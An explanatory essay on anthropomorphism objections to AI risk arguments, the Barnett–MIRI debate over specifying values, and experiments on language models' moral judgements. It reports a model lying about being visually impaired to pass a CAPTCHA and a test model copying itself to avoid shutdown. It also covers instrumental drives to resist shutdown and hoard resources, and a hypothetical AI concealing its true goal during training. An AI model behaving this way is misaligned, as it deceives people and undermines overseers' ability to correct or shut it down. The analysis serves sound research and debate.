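Turing proposed to educate a child machine, and Good imagined engineers working up to a baby Newton. Chollet used the comparison with children to argue against the seed AI. Children who grow up in the wild, he wrote, don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language when they return. In a summary of his essay that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet wrote that human intelligence is mostly stored in civilisation and that our environment limits us more than our brains do. On this view, an AI that tried to become brilliant on its own would face the same limits.

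This argument also reasons from people to machines. Yudkowsky replied that children have always grown up around other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could manage without them. The visual cortex develops badly without light, but only because our ancestors always had light. He offered Go as a counterexample. People learn the game from old records and teachers, and the most talented person alive could not reinvent that knowledge alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started without any, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human.

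However, Go is unusually well suited to learning alone. It has exact rules and a definite winner, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anyone. Some programming tasks are similar, but medicine is not, because a cleverer doctor can't make a ten-year trial finish sooner. Yudkowsky said that he had never claimed a mind could solve problems independently of its environment. An isolated seed AI might still acquire some dangerous skills through self-play, but it would not learn what people want.

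The seed AI picture also draws on the idea of the lone genius, and this source is more open to the charge of anthropomorphism. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that human geniuses make one or two breakthroughs, get stuck on their great idea, and oppose all progress until a younger generation arrives. He argued that a mind of equal genius that didn't age or make excuses for its mistakes could go through the whole cycle by itself. This argument starts with a person and removes the faults, a method he warns against earlier in the same chapter. He writes there that an unselfish AI is not a person with the selfishness removed, because it never had any. Similarly, an AI without human vanity may still get stuck for reasons that don't apply to humans.

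### Drives for power and survival

The best-known charge of anthropomorphism is that the seed AI picture gives machines an urge to survive and dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker has written that such stories project alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that the wish to dominate comes from our history as social animals, not from intelligence.

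Yudkowsky agreed with most of this in 2001. He described selfishness as something evolution adds to a mind, and thought it silly to imagine a rebellious AI with a "hidden, burning resentment". He wrote that even an AI set on exterminating humanity would not make speeches about how humanity's time was over. An AI that took over would do so because this helped it achieve some other goal.

The researcher Steve Omohundro developed that argument in 2008. In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Omohundro predicts that an AI will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety, unless its makers take special precautions. These behaviours would follow from the nature of systems that pursue goals, without anyone having programmed them. Bostrom later also argued that staying in operation, keeping one's goals and having more resources are useful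 for almost any final goal. Similarly, a chess program that learns by playing itself comes to protect its queen because the queen helps it win, though it has no fear of losing her.

Friendly behaviour can arise in the same way. Yudkowsky noted that an AI living among equals has a reason to cooperate with anyone who could help or hurt it, even if its only goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake. But that reason lasts only while they can do so, and loyal friendship that continues after it stops being useful would need a different source.

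Mitchell objects that people don't work like this. In her example, reported in Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, someone asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. The usual reply, from Stuart Russell, is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Both points are correct, and a small calculation shows how they are compatible.

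Suppose a robot assigns a value of 1 to its owner getting coffee and 0 to her not getting it. Each coffee machine breaks down one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The robot's expected value is 0.99 with one machine, 0.9999 with two, and 0.999999 with three. If its values count nothing against acquiring another machine, it never stops acquiring them, because each one raises the expected value. If its values subtract 0.001 for each extra machine, because somebody else needs the money or the kitchen, the robot gets one spare, which gains 0.0099, and then stops, because a third machine would gain only 0.000099.

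So the drive for resources comes from goals that give too little weight to what the resources are worth to others, not from human psychology. People who fetch coffee have many other wishes, including the wish not to be a nuisance, and these limit what they will do to get it. Loosemore reasonably objects that Omohundro's AI would have to be fanatically single-minded. But the AI would give no weight to any competing consideration its makers forgot to include.

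Mitchell thinks the obsessive AI of these stories is modelled on the corporation, an idea she takes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. This may explain where the stories came from, but it does little to support the charge of anthropomorphism. A corporation has no hormones or ancestors, and it collects resources because they help it make a profit. However, people run corporations, so they aren't a clean example of pursuing a goal without human nature.

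The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has a different objection. He told Quanta Magazine that a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps maintaining itself. Such a machine would put its survival ahead of the tasks we gave it, so it would often refuse to work. He may be right about what it takes to care about one's own existence, but the argument from goals requires only that a system choose actions that keep it running when this helps with its task.

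The Quanta essay is more persuasive about evidence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, got past a test meant to keep out robots by hiring a worker online and claiming to be visually impaired. In fact, researchers had told the model to hire a person, and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another pioneer of neural networks, described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. The essay traces this to a test in which researchers instructed the model to promote renewable energy at all costs, told it that "nothing else matters", and gave it an email explaining both the coming shutdown and how it might copy itself. (Hinton said that he had relied on a different document, Anthropic's report on Claude 4.)

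Given these details, the tests don't prove a spontaneous will to live. But in the second test, the researchers gave the model a goal about energy, not survival. If it copied itself to pursue that goal, it did what Omohundro's argument predicts, though the result is weak evidence for how a system would behave without such heavy prompting. And GPT-4 came up with the story about poor eyesight itself.

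### One agent with one purpose

The seed AI is a single agent that keeps one purpose while everything else about it changes. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI development could instead produce a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One might design chips while another tests code. Together, the services could automate AI research, so that improvements led to further improvements without any single system pursuing a long-term goal.

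Bender goes further and denies that "artificial intelligence" names one kind of thing. Programs that fold proteins, play chess and translate documents are separate systems, she writes, and lumping them together creates the illusion of something that can learn flexibly. This is right about protein folding and chess programs but less convincing about language models, since a single model can translate a letter, write a program and hold a conversation.

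Yudkowsky's picture does not depend on a humanlike self. He expected a young AI to notice particular parts of its own mind before the whole, and thought its eventual idea of itself would include different things from ours. In the reply that MIRI published, he wrote that it makes little difference whether we picture "a hundred agents or a single agency" if the whole behaves from outside as though it were pursuing a goal. Most of Drexler's case concerns whether that condition holds, since a hundred services that nobody coordinates may have no common goal. But customers want coordination. Someone planning a trip wants one assistant to compare flights, book a hotel and sort out the visa, and companies already sell systems that carry out plans with many steps.

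If Drexler is right about how AI develops, developers don't have to get one goal right at the start. They could replace a faulty chip-design service, and nothing in the code-testing service's task would lead it to interfere. This would remove much of the timing problem, at least until somebody connected the services into an agent and gave it a long task.

### Systems trained on human writing

In a 2001 footnote to his punch-in-the-nose example, Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly stupid AI could find the answer "punch back" in its memories of human literature. He thought it might equally well burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. Drawing responses from human writing is close to the normal case for language models, since they learn from that writing before anything else, and researchers can test which human traits they have picked up.

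*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains how this could happen. To predict text, a network has to model the people in it. Suppose Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue this story well, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. By training on an enormous amount of text, it learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this account, it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, much as a reader attributes them to David.

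The account predicts that training a model to give a certain reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and it then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Somebody who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious. When researchers trained on the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the model did not become malicious in general, which fits the account because writing insecure code on request shows only that you follow instructions.

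A different team trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for the public, gives further evidence. Claude told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues also describe a test in which someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in its later training had encouraged that goal. The model had presumably read about paperclips in discussions of dangerous AI.

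Bender would attribute some of this to the reader. People understand language by imagining a mind behind it, even when there isn't one. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. He was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he wouldn't see her conversation with it. This tendency to imagine a mind is a good reason not to rely on what a chatbot says about itself. It is a weaker objection to the experiments with insecure code and German, because they measured changes in what the models did. Researchers have also found patterns inside a network that are active when it processes text about people being secretive or sycophantic. When they artificially strengthened these patterns, the Assistant behaved in the same way.

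Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network could have aims of its own and play the Assistant only because this serves them. At the other, it could have no aims and be more like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. They admit that it is often hard to say whether a given behaviour supports the account, and that the answer may change for future models. Their case also benefits from the number of characters the model can draw on, since almost any behaviour resembles that of some character.

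If the account is even roughly correct, it weakens both charges of anthropomorphism. A language model has a plausible source of common sense, because it was trained on text by people who had some. The same text is also a source of the traits that Pinker and LeCun expect a machine to lack. The model has no evolutionary history, but the people who wrote the text do, and they wrote plenty about revenge and ambition. A language model could even write, in a few seconds, the speech that Yudkowsky guaranteed no AI would give, explaining to us that humans had had their time.

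### Which parts of the picture survive

The charge of anthropomorphism is strongest against the story of a single mind that starts out nearly empty, grows up alone and gets better at everything at once. That story borrows heavily from children and geniuses, and language models have developed differently. But recursive self-improvement doesn't require such a mind. A company full of AI services could also improve itself recursively, and might do it faster than a lone system because it would have more hardware and more people to find mistakes.

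The argument about resources also still applies to any system that pursues an open-ended goal and gives too little weight to what others lose. It is also still reasonable to ask where an AI's common sense would come from. There is still no good answer for a machine that learned everything by playing against itself. A language model gets its common sense from human writing, and its developers then have to find out which of the people in that writing it has come to resemble.

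## Does a language model's grasp of values make the goal easier to specify?

If language models already have some common sense about what people want, developers might use it to specify the goal of a more powerful system. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had brought this close, and that researchers at MIRI had said it would be hard. They replied that he had misread them. The dispute is partly about what people said ten years earlier, and partly about whether a model's ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones makes it much easier to give an AI good goals.

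### The mother in the burning building

In a 2007 essay, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a chosen outcome more likely by resetting time whenever something else happens. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't take requests in English, so you set it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre.

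You could add that she must be alive, but then she might come out horribly burned. If you rule out burns, some other bad outcome will still satisfy the wish. Yudkowsky argued that your judgements about all the possible rescues would take a long, though finite, description, and that they don't reduce to a single value such as happiness. This claim is known as the complexity of value. The pump has no mind and can't misunderstand anyone, so the story is about how much a wish has to specify, not whether machines can understand English.

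MIRI's researchers discussed the practical side of this as value identification, which Arbital described as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent. Ideally, a function would take a complete physical description of the universe and return how good that universe is. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, he used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. He called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and his first explanation was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Soares split the remaining work into designing a process that learns the right objective and making sure the system pursues it.

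### What Barnett claimed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), Barnett agreed that nobody at MIRI had doubted that a superintelligence would understand people, and that they had always expected making it care to be an additional difficulty. He rejected the cruder case against MIRI, that its researchers expected AI never to understand human values and GPT-4 proved them wrong. He later added a note at the top of the post asking readers not to take that version away from it.

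Barnett's claim was about whether people can use an AI's understanding of human values to specify a goal. This requires more than the AI understanding those values, but it doesn't require the AI to care about them. An AI that understood human values perfectly would be no help if it lied or stayed silent about them. GPT-4 answers when people ask it, and he thought its answers were nearly as good as an average person's.

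| What exists | What people can do with it | Barnett's view of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of human values somewhere inside a system | Nothing, if the system lies or won't answer | Has it, but nobody disputed that AI could |
| A function that people can query | Score any outcome they can describe, and train other systems on the scores | Comes close to supplying it |
| An AI that pursues what the function scores highly | Let it act on its own | Not established |

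Suppose a company is training a rescue robot. It could describe thousands of simulated rescues to a language model, ask how good each one was, and reward the robot accordingly. The model would give the exploding gas main a terrible score even if nobody had mentioned explosions. People could score the rescues too, but a model can score millions of them cheaply.

Barnett thought this general strategy had a more than 50 per cent chance of working to his satisfaction. He listed several problems it leaves open, including how to make the trained system really pursue the intended goal, how to supervise work that people can't judge, and how to prevent catastrophic bugs.

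He was right that MIRI's researchers had presented specification as a hard problem in its own right. In the broom story, the broom faithfully pursues a faulty objective. But his definition of value identification came from a three-sentence entry on Arbital. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, said he couldn't tell whether "pinpointing" outcomes to an agent in that entry meant getting them into the agent's beliefs or its goals. GPT-4 was a great advance on the problem if the entry meant beliefs, but had shown much less if it meant goals.

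### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would give a thumbs up. He thought the complexity of wishes mattered because it makes the target complex, and the hard part is getting that target into the AI's preferences. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well use them, but they don't address what makes it hard to build. The comparison is harsher than his argument supports, because physics rules out perpetual motion, while nothing we know rules out giving an AI the goal its makers want.

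Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was answering a claim Barnett had expressly disowned. The complaint was fair, but Yudkowsky's reply also bears on the claim Barnett did make. If getting a goal into the AI is most of the problem, a better function for scoring outcomes helps only with the rest. Soares estimated that choosing a goal worth pursuing is less than 20 per cent of the problem.

Bensinger responded to the suggestion that a program could now specify human values very briefly, by calling GPT-4 and asking it what is good. He pointed out that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks telephones solved part of the alignment problem. A commenter replied that a person on the phone wouldn't know the context, would think too slowly, and couldn't advise on every decision. The commenter argued that a language model can be part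 of the system that makes the decisions, and can judge a plan with the same world model the system used to form it. The commenter compared this to consulting somebody as clever as you who is plugged directly into your brain.

This is a good answer for systems built from language models, and it explains why a model might be more useful than a human adviser of equal moral judgement. But it doesn't show that the system would follow the advice. A planner that shares a world model with its adviser may also share the adviser's mistakes, and the adviser would then approve plans that an outsider might question.

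Soares had a different objection, which was that the hard part of specifying values had always been finding concepts that remain good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He thought ordinary people can't find such concepts directly either, so being as good as a person at moral questions wouldn't be enough.

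The more powerful a system is, the more likely it is to find mistakes in the function that scores its plans. Suppose a scoring function judges a million possible plans correctly, except that it gives the highest score to one catastrophic plan. Someone who looks at ten plans at random has a one in 100,000 chance of seeing that plan. A system that searches all million and picks the one with the highest score will choose it every time. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, made the related point that the same values might be safe in a chatbot and unsafe in a robot, because a robot has more ways to exploit any difference between its values and ours.

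Barnett replied that MIRI's standard had been more modest than this suggests. Yudkowsky had written that he used "alignment" to mean getting an AI that almost certainly wouldn't kill everyone, and that he wasn't asking for satisfactory answers to disputed moral questions. Bensinger agreed that an AI need not solve new problems in moral philosophy. He would be satisfied with one that built the technology for scanning human brains and running them on computers, accepted correction throughout, and then shut itself down.

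Another commenter thought that Barnett and MIRI meant different things by "human values". In this view, Barnett meant what people say when you ask them, and MIRI meant something like coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would conclude after much more thought. GPT-4 can supply a good deal of the first, but the second might require new moral ideas that are as hard to come up with as new science. Barnett's case is strongest for an AI with a limited job, such as curing cancer without harming patients. Such an AI mostly needs the first kind of values, and Arbital had described even these limited tasks as difficult to specify.

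### The order in which abilities arrived

A commenter who goes by Gallabytes argued that the timing was the surprise. On this account, Yudkowsky had expected AI to grasp human concepts only after it became superintelligent or very slightly before, too late to use them in setting its goals. Language models acquired these concepts much earlier, so of the three moments of goal, concepts and resistance, the concepts came first.

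Some evidence supports this reading. In 2010 someone on LessWrong wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky praised the line. Bensinger accepted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science. But he denied that this made the old argument wrong. He said that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that machines would master language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky wouldn't have replied that this solved a major part of the problem. Another commenter thought the 2010 line was a forecast of speed. On that interpretation, its writer doubted that getting from English to controlling the Earth would take as long as the decades computers needed to get from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters.

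AI systems acquired language early, which does give developers things to try. Gallabytes suggested making a system reason in ordinary text so that people can read its thoughts. Bensinger noted that MIRI had begun a similar project, but he didn't consider it a breakthrough. Someone on MIRI's side replied that deep learning was a large setback, because nobody can easily tell what goes on inside such a network, and that the central role of language models was a small gain.

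People still argue over the old forecasts. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a reassessment of Yudkowsky's pessimism, quotes a critic who had read a lot of MIRI's writing and, around 2018 or 2019, found one scenario completely implausible: a seed AI that improves itself within days or months, before anyone has seen anything remotely comparable. People now say they never actually predicted this, and that their model just didn't rule it out. The critic is unsure whether that is true. In 2001, at least, Yudkowsky did call an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely scenario.

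### Twenty bits

The technical question behind the dispute, as a commenter on Barnett's post put it, is how long a description of the goal has to be once the system has a world model. Some invented figures make this easier to follow.

The length of a goal's description is measured in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. Suppose it would take a million bits to define "what is good for people" in a program that knows nothing about the world. If a language model has already learned a million concepts, including this one, picking it out takes only log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. The goal might then shrink to "pursue concept number 417,302".

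The complexity remains, but in the world model. Martin Randall, another participant, estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times bigger than the human genome, so its grasp of values is not evidence that values are simple. Barnett agreed that simplicity wasn't his point. He cared about having an explicit representation of values that developers can use.

The trouble is that the model has other concepts too. "What raters approve" also takes about 20 bits to pick out, and it fits the ratings that developers use in training at least as well. Suppose there are 1,000 ratings, and in ten of them a confident but false answer fooled the raters. A learner that prefers short explanations adds together two costs:

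total bits = bits to pick out the goal + extra bits for ratings that the goal gets wrong

If the learner allows a 1 per cent chance that any given rating departs from the goal, a rating that departs takes log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6, more bits to encode than one that agrees.

| Goal | Written from scratch | Picked out of the world model | Ten misleading ratings | Total with the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
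| What is good for people | 1,000,000 | 20 | 66 | 86 |
| What raters approve | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The world model made the right goal far easier to specify, but the learner still selects the wrong one. A better world model wouldn't change this if it reduced both totals by the same amount, because the selection depends on the difference between them. Developers therefore have to improve the ratings or find some other way to favour the goal they want. Without the ten misleading ratings, the totals would be equal, and the ratings wouldn't indicate which goal the developers meant.

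Soares recalled that Yudkowsky had long used a similar pair of hypotheses, in which an AI's goal is either what humans value or what humans give a thumbs up. The AI could test these by building something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing how they rate it. If they rate it highly, the AI concludes that approval is the goal.

Training adjusts a real network's weights gradually, without adding up bits as in this example, and nobody can calculate how long a given goal's description is inside GPT-4. The example shows only why a short description of the right goal is not enough.

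The commenter also raised a worse possibility, that an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it could pursue that goal later, as Bostrom's AI with the electrodes does. If 1,000 such goals were as short as the right one and fitted the ratings equally well, training would have a one in 1,001 chance of producing the right one. But this assumes that training produces a system that has long-term goals and reasons about its own training. The commenter thought that predicting text might be an even easier goal for training to pick out, and that it was unclear which kind of goal training would produce.

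Using a language model as the scorer, as Barnett proposed, doesn't eliminate the rival goals. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished three goals that a system trained on the scores might acquire: outcomes the scorer rates highly, outcomes it would rate highly if nobody had tampered with it, and outcomes that are actually good for people. Barnett had the second in mind. Kokotajlo imagined a system with that goal reading a paper that contains a harmful piece of text which the scorer, working normally, happens to rate very highly. The system would then have a reason to produce that text, even after training ended.

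### Whether training corrects goals as it corrects beliefs

Factual errors hold a system back as it develops, but a mistaken goal doesn't necessarily do so. MIRI's defenders say that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad goals.

A critic answered that developers choose what training penalises. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, the system is penalised for bad conduct just as it is for bad predictions. Training can also teach finer distinctions as the system improves. Once it has learned not to lie, for instance, trainers can penalise it for refusing to lie to a murderer. The critic saw no reason to think that a system develops separate wants that the training never affected.

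The reply was that training acts on what a system does. Imagine developers who want an AI to make diamonds. One AI wants diamonds. Another wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that making diamonds now is the best way to be able to do that later. Both make diamonds, so the developers reward both. This shows that good behavior doesn't prove a good goal. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce the second AI, which, unlike the first, needs a goal nobody rewarded and a plan for hiding it.

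Some participants doubted that anyone can say whether GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences or has them. Its developers trained it first to predict text, but we can't infer from that how it works inside. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI on the history, was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences. He thought the problem was getting powerful AI systems to care robustly. They would have to care about nothing that conflicts with our preferences, apply those preferences correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much greater pressure to get results. He said he would become more hopeful if developers could build models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, even when the models have no extra filters. This version of MIRI's position is easier to assess than the claim that models only predict, because Kovarik described evidence that would count against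 it.

### Natural concepts and the pointers problem

Alignment researcher John Wentworth described a hopeful scenario in his 2020 post "Alignment by Default". He suspected that many concepts are natural, meaning that very different learners will arrive at them because they summarise information useful for predicting the world. "Tree" is a likely example. If human values form a natural concept, a system that learns to predict the world will acquire it along the way. Developers could then train the system on imperfect examples of good outcomes, and it might settle on whichever of its existing concepts fits them best. Wentworth thought this could happen but didn't expect it.

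Children learn "tree" even if their parents sometimes point at a large shrub. Random mistakes would also do less harm in the example with 1,000 ratings. If the raters had made ten random mistakes, knowing what raters approve wouldn't help predict which ten, and both goals would need the extra 66 bits. The wrong goal has an advantage only when the mistakes follow a pattern, as when people are fooled by confident falsehoods. Alignment by default therefore depends a good deal on what kind of mistakes people make.

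Wentworth also described what he called the pointers problem. People's values are about things in their own models of the world. Suppose Ruth wants her brother in Canada to be happy. She can't observe his happiness directly or define it in terms of atoms. His happiness is part of her model of him, which she uses to make sense of his phone calls. An AI pursuing Ruth's goal has to find what corresponds to his happiness in its own world model, and there may be no exact match. If she also wants her late father's spirit to be at peace, and there are no spirits, the AI has to decide what would satisfy that wish. The diamond-making AI had the same problem when its new physics contained no type-6 objects.

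In the 2023 discussion, Wentworth asked readers to imagine a learner with unlimited computing power that predicts by simulating the physics of the universe from enormous numbers of starting conditions. It could predict what a person would say about a moral dilemma by simulating the person's atoms. Yet it might contain nothing that represents "good", in which case developers would have no concept to connect a goal to, however fluent its answers were. Wentworth found these ideas very hard to convey. He thought most earlier explanations had reduced them to flawed analogies, and he called his own post on the pointers problem mediocre.

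Language models are a more favourable case than the physics simulator. They learned from people's descriptions of the world, and they don't have the computing power to simulate atoms, so they have to use concepts closer to ordinary human ones. But a pattern inside a network that matches "happiness" in ordinary conversation may not match it in the strange situations a superintelligence could create.

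### Pointing at people instead of listing their values

Barnett wrote a year later that his language had been careless and that he could have prevented some of the misreading, but he had not changed his mind about the substance. Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of that supplement, accepts that a goal could point at what people are trying to do instead of listing every human value. In 2023, Soares had similarly guessed that pointing indirectly was probably the right way to describe goodness to a computer. The two camps agree, at least, that the number of human values is not the main obstacle.

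Yudkowsky and Soares still think that current training is too crude to give an AI such a goal. They warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice, because its good conduct in training is weak evidence of what it would do with far more options. They also think that a slight wish for people to get what they want wouldn't help much, because the AI's other wishes would interfere. Humans who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wished to preserve humans might similarly want to change us.

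Many different goals can produce the same behavior, but training doesn't pick among them at random. A system that learned from human writing may be much more likely to end up with some goals than with others.

The supplement also treats an AI's willingness to let people correct it as much more important than its exact notion of human values. Bensinger had expected this willingness to take far fewer bits to specify than the conduct of a trustworthy human, which would take far fewer than coherent extrapolated volition. He still thought that the willingness would take many bits to specify, that training for competence would work against it, and that nobody could safely let an AI practice being a superintelligence.

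One participant on MIRI's side argued that language models can't help much with specifying the goal, because ideas such as accepting correction or having little impact on the world aren't ordinary human values and so aren't in the training text. A critic replied that the training text does include these ideas, since people write about them. The critic's argument is stronger, because models can now learn from the debate itself. Yet a model that has the concept of accepting correction presumably also has the concept of appearing to accept it. If developers reward only what they can see, a model with either goal will earn the same reward until it has a chance to avoid correction unnoticed.

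## What experiments show about models' understanding and their conduct

A language model may know what its user meant and still do something else. Some researchers test models' understanding by comparing their moral judgements with people's, and others test their conduct by watching what they do when a forbidden shortcut would raise their score.

Most of the work on judgement tests whether a model can predict what people will say or approve, and only a little tests whether it grasps the intended meaning of a text or rule. No experiment directly tests whether a model knows what people would want after ideal reflection. Researchers often don't state these differences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, which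 can reduce a complicated cultural idea to a choice between two options.

### Predicting what people will say

Early experiments treated morality as a prediction problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, GPT-3 and similar models showed some promise on ETHICS, a 2020 test of whether models can predict how people generally respond to moral dilemmas. Researchers trained another model, Delphi, on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Delphi handled small changes to a case better.

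By 2023, the problem of predicting people's moral judgments with language models looked close to solved. Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the morality of 464 scenarios, from yelling at a server to harming someone, and compared its ratings with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which is sceptical about using models in place of human participants, gives the correlation as 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly in step.

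However, a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still contain large errors. Suppose people rate a theft at −2, a walk in the park at 0 and a rescue at 2, and a model rates them at −4, 1 and 4. The model gets every rating wrong, but the correlation is 0.99. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the ratings correlated highly, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions too high and bad ones too low.

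Models also exaggerate majority preferences when choosing between two options. The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models mostly side with the majority, but make almost the same choice every time where people are divided. If 60 per cent of people would spare the younger of two pedestrians, a model that spares the younger one every time matches the majority view but does not reflect the disagreement. This would be a serious fault in an AI meant to act only where people's wishes agree, as Yudkowsky proposed for coherent extrapolated volition.

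Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested whether models that reach the same verdict as people also attribute the same motives. In their scenario, a physician either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They used published ratings from two groups of people, 125 who read the story as a recent event in their own team and 742 who read it as something they had heard about afterwards. Five models then rated the physician while simulating people with matching demographic profiles. The table compares the group of 125 with the models given the same version of the story, showing how ratings on a six-point scale changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

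| What the raters judged | People | Lowest and highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, but they also suspected more hostility. The models matched the first reaction and mostly missed the second. They were supposed to answer as people would, so this was a mistake even though their answers may have been fairer to the physician. A hospital that relied on them might underestimate how much resentment a whistleblower would face.

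Some of these errors also didn't show up in the correlations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave almost the same character rating to a physician who kept quiet (4.09) and one who went to the newspaper (4.08), yet its average ratings for the four versions of the story correlated with people's at 0.92. Wu and Dreher don't know why the models differ from people. They note that the models often gave the highest possible rating, which makes some of the comparisons less reliable.

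### Advice that sounds right

Dillion and colleagues later tested whether people would approve of a model's moral advice, in two studies described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than explanations from other people. In the second, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas and that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. GPT-4o scored higher on every measure except nuance, where there was no significant difference.

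The researchers did not tell participants that some of the advice came from an AI, though participants could often identify the AI's advice. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar criticism of an earlier experiment, in which people compared ten pairs of moral explanations by GPT-4 and undergraduates. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks such results should be treated with caution because the questions readers send to Appiah are so difficult.

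These experiments show that a model can write advice people like, which is a good reason to think it can predict what they will like. Because the experiments measure only approval, they do not show that the advice is sound. If raters reward warm language as well as good judgement, a model trained on their ratings will learn some of both.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares predicting moral opinion to predicting people's answers in arithmetic. Many people wrongly believe that multiplying always makes a number bigger. A system that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat this mistake, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Similarly, a perfect predictor of moral opinion would repeat people's moral mistakes.

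Researchers can at least check whether a model's moral answers are consistent with one another. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in four studies, in which they asked models to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them (*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, abstract). Dolan (2025) reports the results in more detail in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

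The first study gave 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that pitted self-interest against the good of a group. On the group problems, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. In the moral dilemmas, they were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was phrased. For example, a model might say no when Anna asks whether she should report her boss, and no again when she asks whether she should stay silent.

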